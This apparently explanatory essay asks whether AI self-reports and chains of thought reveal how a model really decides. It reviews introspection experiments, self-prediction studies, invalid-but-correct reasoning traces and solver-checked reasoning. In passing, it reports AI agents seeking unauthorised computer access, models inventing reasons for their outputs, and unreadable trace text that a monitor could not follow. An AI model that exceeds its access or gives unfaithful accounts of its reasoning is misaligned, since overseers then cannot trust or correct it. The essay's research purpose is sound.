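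Participants may also not have said what they believed. Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their own data may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Thinking aloud and reporting weights

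The reliability of people's reports also depends on when they are asked. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can report reliably on what is currently in their short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 24 by 3 aloud may say "three fours are 12, carry the 1" without needing a theory about multiplication. If they explain afterwards, they have to rely on memory and may fill any gaps with guesses. Asking people to justify each step as they work can change how they do the task.

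One later study found substantial forgetting or invention in people's after-the-fact accounts of every task it used. The researchers concluded that no one should assume a verbal report is valid on theoretical grounds without testing it. This applies to thinking aloud too. Nisbett and Wilson had asked their questions afterwards, often within seconds. They left open whether people could do better if trained in introspection or interrupted during the process.

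A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation, because the model writes it before answering. But people who think aloud can fail to mention something that influenced them, much as models leave out hints planted in their prompts.

More recent evidence is kinder to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent. Suppose two flats have these scores out of ten:

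| | Affordability | Short commute |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 6 | 2 |
| Flat B | 4 | 7 |

Flat A is rated 6 for affordability and 2 for its commute, and flat B is rated 4 and 7. A person who gives affordability three times the weight of the commute scores A at 3 × 6 + 2 = 20 and B at 3 × 4 + 7 = 19, so they choose A. A person who weights the two equally chooses B, by 11 to 8. From enough such choices, researchers can estimate a person's weights and compare them with the weights the person reports. The method also allows for people who choose in other ways. Across five studies, people's reports matched their choices fairly well. Morris presents the results as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose.

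These findings can be reconciled with the stocking experiment. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, as rent and commuting time are. But if people relied only on a theory that everyone shares, they could not correctly report that one person cares three times as much about rent as about commuting time while a neighbour cares equally about both. People who report such individual weights correctly must have some information about themselves, although they might get it by remembering earlier choices. A loan officer could be right about how much weight she gives to income and still not realise that an applicant's accent affects her.

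### The double-standard argument

If people cannot fully account for their own decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
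2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The concern is therefore a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with evidence that people often invent reasons after the fact and do not know their real motives. They include experts in this, citing a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge may state how much weight each factor had in deciding a prison sentence, but nobody can see how the judge arrived at those weights.

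The second premise relies on what people accept from one another. If Mary says she stayed home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks for a record of her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of a machine's decision should likewise give reasons that people can use, without describing the machine's internal workings. For example, an insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in CK's case.

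Their position is milder than Hill's summary suggests. They support a right to an explanation, and they want stricter checks on high-stakes decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. They also accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They oppose rules such as the one a UK House of Lords committee recommended in 2018, which would delay the use of some systems until they could fully explain their decisions.

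Many people seem to apply a double standard. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people are more tolerant of human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand them. People may still have good reasons for this preference, even if it rests partly on a mistake.

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. The hidden processes behind human decisions are similar from person to person and change slowly, and we know from long experience roughly what they lead to. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, and their hidden processes may produce harms that no person would cause, including new forms of discrimination. Hill's most extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A bank that has employed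 loan officers for decades knows a good deal about their failings, but much less about those of a model released last month. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard and identifies two kinds of situation that call for one.

### Where people and models differ

A person who gives a reason can be held to it. Colleagues can question a manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and they will object if she hires someone less experienced the next day. Courts can question her under oath. Giving a reason also seems to affect people's later choices. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, participants who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. So a reason that was false for the first decision may still predict later ones fairly well. A model's explanation can influence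 what the model writes later in the same conversation, but it doesn't change the weights the model will use for the next applicant.

Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that a machine cannot face dismissal, fines or prison. They reply that people need such penalties because their motives can lead them to behave badly, whereas machines have no such motives. This was a reasonable reply in 2018 for software that calculates credit scores, but it is much less convincing for agents like those at OpenAI that sought unauthorised access to computer systems. Penalties can still fall on the company that deploys a model, but the company then needs a way to find out what the model did and why.

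However, researchers can examine a model in ways that would be impossible or unacceptable with a person. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from a group of shoppers, because they could not make one shopper forget her first choice and choose again with the stockings in a different order. Similarly, a loan officer who has to decide the same case again under another name may recognise it. An auditor can run both kinds of test on a model, because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers with access to the weights can also suppress part of a model's internal activity, as they did with the features for numbers ending in 6.

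The first premise therefore combines two questions, how reliable self-reports are and how far outsiders can test the decision-maker. Models and people may well be about equally unreliable when the only evidence is what they say about their own reasons, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's explanation as a rationalisation while accepting a manager's without question. But a model is far more open to outside testing than a person, if its owner allows it. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms had more potential for transparency than people. Algorithms do have more potential in this respect, and it is reasonable to require tests of a model that no manager could undergo.

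The same access allows a more direct test of introspection than Nisbett and Wilson could run. Researchers can insert a known state into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything.

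## Concepts inserted into a model: testing self-reports against a known cause

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted known concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and compared the models' reports with what had been inserted.

### How concept injection works

To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the values in one of its layers just before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average values for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference, known as a concept vector, is a list of numbers that roughly captures what is particular to bread. In a new conversation, the researcher adds it to the model's values in the same layer:

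*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* stands for the model's own values, *v* for the concept vector and α for the strength of the injection.

In the new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and does so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes before using the word for the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Another Claude model graded the responses.

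With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models claimed a detection in 100 trials. After weak injections, the model usually just denied detecting anything. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model stopped answering the question and wrote about the concept as if it were in the room.

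Lindsey tested whether an injection simply pushes a model towards saying yes by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The share of yes answers did not rise. In another test, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it did not have to claim a detection to talk about an injected concept such as bread. It still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

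### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspection:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. After three sentences about bread, any reader could infer what the model was primed to discuss.
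- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

A report can meet the first three conditions without meeting the fourth. Suppose the injection makes "bread" the most likely next word in almost any sentence. When asked what it is thinking about, the model writes "I am thinking about" and then "bread". This report is true, depends on the injection and does not rely on earlier text, but the model could produce it without internally representing that a thought about bread was present.

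Successful trials meet the first three criteria. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Answering yes to a question about an unexpected thought takes a step beyond saying "bread", but Lindsey did not find the representation itself. Even a successful reply may contain unchecked claims, such as a remark that the thought feels "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a grounded claim and an invented one can appear in the same reply. Lindsey forced the model to answer an unrelated question with "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. It usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread pattern into the model's activity from before that answer, the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes gave a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model was evidently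 using its earlier internal activity to judge whether the word was its own, but it made up the reason, much as people do when they defend a photograph they did not choose.

### Detecting something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B claimed a detection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at its best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concepts, and they did not. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but arrives at the name by other means, and that it names the right concept when it does because the injection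 has made that word more likely.

They found no false alarms either, in 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But under one of the better injection settings, Qwen also said yes to strange control questions. It said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either control question, but injection clearly makes this model more willing to agree with strange claims about experiences and thoughts.

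In Lindsey's design, "somebody altered my internal values" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two statements by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its internal values. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections too. They still could not distinguish injection from manipulation through the text when given a separate option for the latter.

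Identifying the source of a disturbance is harder than detecting the disturbance, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know the source. But an auditor needs to know it, because a concept that came from a document in the prompt calls for a different remedy from one the model learned in training.

Detection rates also depend heavily on wording and training. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed the internal pattern behind refusals from Gemma 3 27B, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to refuse also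 teaches them to deny having internal states. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself.

### A gate and a router

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They showed three open models a list of ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one token or injected nothing, without changing the visible text. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or with "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so they needed no judge.

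Two groups of attention heads affected the answer. Changing the outputs of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers changed whether the model reported a position. Changing the outputs of one or two "router" heads in a later layer changed which position it reported.

To see how the groups work together, the researchers started from a run without an injection. They copied in gate outputs from a run with the concept at, say, position 3, and router outputs from a run with it at position 7. The models answered 7 far more often than 3, as the last two columns show:

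| Model | Right position, concept injected | "None", nothing injected | Position from router | Position from gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the results varied widely among them. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also used concepts that had worked well in earlier trials.

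Giving the router heads the location did not fully restore the report when the gate heads kept their normal outputs. A model can therefore contain usable information about a change and still answer "none".

Macar and colleagues had traced yes-or-no detection to a broadly similar arrangement, in which some features promote a default "no" and others suppress those features when something unusual happens. These features are in the MLP layers, and disabling whole attention layers made little difference. The studies probably found different circuits, but their tasks also differ, since reporting a position requires moving information between tokens.

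Zou and colleagues argue that their models do more than react to any disturbance, because random patterns of the same size hardly ever led to a right answer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) got a different result with OLMo 3 32B in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered every word of one sentence out of nine, using random patterns in half of the trials and real concepts in the rest, and the model picked the altered sentence 89.6% of the time. Even if it was right in every trial with a real concept, it must have located about 79% of the random patterns. Whether a model can detect a meaningless disturbance seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

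Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal values, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier already scored 98.3% while the model's own answers were at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. The injected patterns were four times the size of the model's typical values, and a disturbance that large is easy to detect. A model that learns to detect it need not have access to anything else about its own computation.

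### Predicting its own behaviour

Injection is artificial, so a second line of research instead asks models about their ordinary behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of answers they had not given. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its answer would be "u".

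Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama's answers. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's answers instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. If everything a model knows about itself came from such evidence, the stronger GPT-4o should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

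They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining its self-predictions. Where the behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to an auditor's concerns, whether Llama would change its answer when a user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of their own long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which would work for one word but not for a whole story.

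Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for a self-prediction advantage. Models differ in their training data and in how they generalise, so each model is more similar to itself than to any other. It may predict itself best for the same reason it predicts similar models fairly well. They compared what models said about sentences, such as whether one was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), similarity between models accounted for the agreement across 21 models, with no sign of privileged access. Lindsey calls what Binder and colleagues measured "self-modeling" and would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

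An accurate report can also come from evidence that anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment by Song and colleagues, in which models reported their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. A second model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

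Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in two studies in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal values. In one study, the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome, and the label described how strongly the model held one of the two beliefs. To test whether predicting the label required access to the model's internal values, Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe on only the initial numerical codes for names such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. For the model's belief in the true answer, the probe got 50% of the labels right for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves.

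This objection affects any audit that treats an accurate self-description as proof of inside knowledge, but not the injection experiments, because their text is identical with and without the injection.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer, a skill auditors could use directly. Training helped considerably, but each model, when trained on data about the other, predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. There was no sign of privileged access. This is fairly good news for auditors, because they could use a separate model to make the predictions instead of relying on testimony from the system under investigation.

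### Decision weights that training instilled

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the reasons behind a choice. As Lindsey describes their work, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions according to randomly generated weights. The models could then report those weights without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense.

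Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, adapted the design to open models. They invented 100 characters, each with five weights between −100 and 100. A model might have to choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, whose weights set how much he cares about noise, price and three other attributes. The training data showed which machine Samsa preferred but not his weights. In a separate conversation, the model had to state the weights.

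Partway through training, Qwen3-32B made good choices but did not accurately report the weights behind them. The weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in training, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83, without any training in reporting. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. Good decisions are therefore no evidence that a model can describe how it makes them.

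Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They trained 32 matched pairs of models and estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

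An auditor could in principle use this test without understanding the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can distinguish the groups but cannot certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues add that a model that reports accurately but scores low might be a "correct confabulator", meaning it is right about its weights for reasons unrelated to how it chooses.

Even an accurate report of weights describes a general policy, which could hold for most decisions but not the one in dispute. According to Singh, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it.

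### From a planted concept to an ordinary answer

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. At Claude Opus 4.1's success rate, a model's denial is weak evidence that no concept was injected. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and the model reports 20 of the injections and raises no false alarms. It then denies an injection in 180 trials, and 80 of those denials (44%) are wrong. That success rate comes from the layer and strength that worked best, which an auditor cannot choose for an influence already present in the model.

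Ordinary influences may be harder for a model to report than injected concepts because they need not be unusual. If a model has learned from its training text to associate certain postcodes with unpaid bills, that association is part of how it normally processes an application, and a mechanism that responds to anomalies might not respond to it. The auditor also needs to know whether the postcode changed the decision, and by how much compared with income, which the name of an active concept doesn't show. None of the injection experiments asked a model for this information. A model that was asked might also give a false account, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

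Self-reports are still useful for finding things to test. For example, an auditor can check a model's claim that it gives income three times the weight of job history against its choices on many applications. If only the correctness of an answer matters, the auditor can ignore how the model reached it and have a program check the written steps.

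## School arithmetic with steps that a program can check

A program can check written steps only if it has something to compare them with, and for most word problems nobody has recorded which steps a correct solution needs. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by using a program to generate the problems. The program first chooses the quantities and which of them depend on which others. These choices determine every step that the solution requires, before the program writes the problem in English. The generated problems are called iGSM, after GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school problems.

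Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on these problems and concluded that the models had learned to reason and plan. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used the same problems to test more narrowly whether such a model's written steps lead to its answer when the answer is correct.

### Organs in a salt marsh

Here is one of the generated problems, reworded in plainer English. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

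The biology is nonsense because the generator picks its nouns from lists. The walruses don't affect the answer, which depends on the number of organs per manatee. The problem never mentions that number, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are both organs.

All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which leaves 16. Every value is therefore between 0 and 22, and the models never have to handle large numbers. The generator's own solution has five steps:

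| Letter | Quantity | Must use | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | – | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 39, leaving 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 336, leaving 14 |

The checking program applies four tests to a model's trace. Each letter must be defined before it is used, each step must use exactly the quantities in the third column, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. At the fourth step, for instance, the program confirms that Q and w already have values, that organs per manatee depends on those two quantities alone, and that 21 + 18 equals 16 modulo 23. It separately compares the model's final answer with the correct one.

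Puduppully and colleagues call a trace valid if it passes all four tests. A trace can fail these tests even when every step follows from the premises. For example, if the problem says that A and Q are equal and a model calculates organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, the program rejects the step even though it is sound.

The program also makes the opposite mistake of accepting wrong traces, because it doesn't check which operation combines the quantities. If the model multiplied Q by w, it would get 10 organs per manatee and a final answer of 3, and the trace would still pass. In a similar case, a problem about the bones in an anteater enclosure, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones per lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones per crocodile. Its answer was 22 instead of 20, but the trace counted as valid.

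### Right answers with invalid steps

The main model in the study has 124 million parameters. Puduppully and colleagues trained it only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, most of them longer than any it had seen:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
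| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these traces (384) had no fault that a reader could find without looking at the problem. Every letter was defined and every sum was right, but in almost all of them some step used the wrong quantity. Most of the others failed because the program could not parse them. In one, the model wrote a capital U after defining only a lowercase u, which a human examiner might forgive. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error.

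A trace can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In 234 of the traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the right result anyway. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Both are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. Some of the 234 may be sound shortcuts, like using A for Q, but the published counts do not separate these from coincidences.

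The 31.6% also depends on how well this model learned. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7% for this model. If their figure is right, at most about 23% of their model's correct answers had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues tried training for twice as long, but this did not close the gap.

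The trend is better evidence than the final percentage. An auditor who had checked this model's traces on familiar problems would have found almost no errors and had no warning of what happened on longer ones.

### Traces that belong to other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. For one model, they paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace of an unrelated problem. When asked about a shark's bones, this model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11.

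For other models, they jumbled the words and symbols in the first part of each trace and left the rest alone. None of these models ever produced a trace that passed the checks. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
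| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 82% for swapped traces is slightly lower than the score in the last row, for a model that wrote no trace. Most of the problems in the first column are short, and the model can solve those internally, whatever it writes. On long problems, the swapped traces were useless, since always answering 0 would score about 15%.

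With 30% of the sentences in its traces jumbled, the model still got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as the model without a trace. In one example, the model began with a string of disordered names, symbols and numbers, then wrote readable steps that used the correct values B = 13 and K = 22, though it had never defined B or K in a readable sentence. The unreadable part, which a monitor could not have followed, apparently helped the model keep track of intermediate results.

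### Steps that the model leaves out

Another reason Ye and colleagues thought their models planned ahead was that the models almost never calculated anything irrelevant, such as the number of walruses. But the training traces never did either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it produced for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model.

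They also changed the question while keeping the rest of the problem's text. If the manatee problem asked only for the number of salivary glands, the last two steps would be unnecessary, but the model tends to include them anyway. Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, the share with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant sentences. More than 90% of the traces still contained nothing unnecessary, so Puduppully and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the ability to leave things out fails under this test.

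Evidence from inside the model is more helpful here. Ye and colleagues used probes on the model's internal values to predict which quantities it would treat as necessary, before it had written any steps. When the model later included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had often already classed it as necessary. So the model selected its steps at least partly in advance, and the trace does not show this selection.

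Puduppully and colleagues accept that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, and they say that their experiments do not measure faithfulness. If a model added A where it should have added Q, and wrote that down, its trace is invalid but may still be faithful.

### From 124 million parameters to large models

The model is tiny by current standards and was trained on only one kind of puzzle. Puduppully and colleagues say that applying their results directly to leading models would be unwarranted. The percentages certainly do not carry over. School arithmetic with 23 steps is probably not new to a leading model, and its free-form reasoning has little in common with these rigid one-line definitions.

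There is reason to expect invalid traces from models of any size, though, because developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not discourage wrong steps that lead to a correct answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose published training method rewards the answer and the format but not the content of the reasoning. They also describe a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, who had people mark errors in solutions to GSM8K problems. Models trained on final answers alone gave wrong answers about as often as models trained on the steps, but they reached more of their correct answers through wrong steps.

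The small model's traces got worse on unfamiliar problems, even though its training traces were flawless and it had no incentive to conceal anything. To test whether a large model's traces do the same, researchers would first need to know which problems are unfamiliar to it, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

In all these experiments the model writes the steps and then writes the answer too, so nothing forces the two to agree. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the second job away from the model. It translates the question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For the manatees, the program could be:

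```
ilea = 18
manatees = ilea + 3
glands = manatees
organs_per_manatee = glands + ilea
print(manatees * organs_per_manatee % 23)
```

The last line multiplies 21 by 39 and prints the remainder after division by 23, which is 14. If the 18 is changed to 17, the program prints 4. When researchers edit a large model's chain of thought, the answer may or may not change, but here the program's text determines the output. The program is therefore a faithful trace of how the interpreter got from these five lines to 14, and we can establish this without looking inside the model.

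The method also raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model on GSM8K problems to 72.3%, from 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the program and then state the answer without running it, accuracy fell to 21.5%, because Codex could often write a correct program that it could not reliably carry out.

*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic puzzles, with formulas in place of arithmetic. It describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems misplaced. If the model had written `ilea * 3` for "3 more than", the program would answer a different question but still record exactly how the interpreter computed that answer.

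The guarantee covers only the answer that the solver computes. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models with two to four billion parameters to write solutions as graphs of operations, which a program then executes. On iGSM, the graphs gave the right answer 59% of the time on average, compared with 49% for models trained on ordinary written solutions. On competition mathematics, the graphs gave the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 61% for free-form reasoning.

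In another test, they changed the meaning of plus, minus, times and divide in GSM8K problems and explained the new meanings in the prompt. Executing the graphs from Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 44% of the time. The researchers also had the model state its own answer after each graph. Only 0.2% of these answers were right, while 42% matched the answers to the original problems, which suggests that the model was recalling them from training. A user who saw a correct graph above such an answer could reasonably assume that the answer came from the graph.

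### Programs that contain the answer already

Even when the solver produces the answer, the program may contain none of the reasoning behind it. A model could work out the manatee problem in its chain of thought and then write a program consisting only of `print(14)`. That program accurately shows where the printed 14 came from, but it doesn't justify the answer.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open-weight reasoning models at tasks such as scheduling meetings and solving logic puzzles. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the attempts the chain of thought did at least some of it. Usually this effort was wasted, because the program searched for the answer from scratch. About 9% of the programs that ran reused part of the answer in the chain of thought,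 and 47 of them simply printed that answer.

Programs that print an answer without computing it repeat the model's mistakes. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, none of the 19 programs of this kind was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 independent programs. When the answer was right, testing the output could not distinguish the two kinds of program.

Warning the models reduced the solving by only about a quarter, while hiding the numbers removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and gave the program the values only when it ran. In the manatee problem, the model would be given *a* ilea and *b* extra manatees, and its program would have to compute (*a* + *b*) × (2*a* + *b*) for any values it received. Without the 18 and the 3, the model could not work out 14 itself and have the program print it.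 An auditor can also run such a program on other numbers to see how it behaves.

### The step that stays with the model

The solver does not show how the model translated the question into a program, a step that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is "still opaque". If a professor's hint led the model to encode a problem in a particular way, the program would contain that encoding but no trace of the hint.

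Translation can also introduce mistakes without any warning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates programs that fail to run, which produce an error message, from programs that run but encode the wrong problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists many errors of the second kind for logical statements, including reversing "if P then Q", writing "some" for "all", swapping the two parties in a relation, and leaving out or inventing a premise. In legal texts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that translation introduced wrong assumptions, and that models sometimes reported a solver's verdict that running the code did not confirm.

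For many questions, the model must supply facts as well as reasoning steps. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, it writes down the density of each, and the solver only compares the two numbers. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to examine programs that had produced correct answers. These reviewers judged 92% of the programs for mathematical word problems completely correct, but only 67% of the programs for general-knowledge questions. One program contained the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India, but still produced the correct answer that Karachi was among Alexander the Great's conquests.

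A careful reader can compare the five-line manatee program with the problem one sentence at a time, which is much easier than auditing a model's internal activity. Automating that comparison is harder. Puduppully and colleagues could automate much of it because iGSM's generator had recorded the correct dependencies before it wrote the English. Questions from real users come without such a record, and creating one requires translating the question first. The same difficulty arises when a model translates a theorem into a proof assistant's language.

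## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof of 17 million lines checked by machine

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write proofs in a formal language and a small checker examines every inference. In November 2026 mathematicians used it to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could yet explain the argument from beginning to end. The check gave them excellent reason to believe the theorem, but they knew very little about how the proof had come about.

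### Statements as types, proofs as terms

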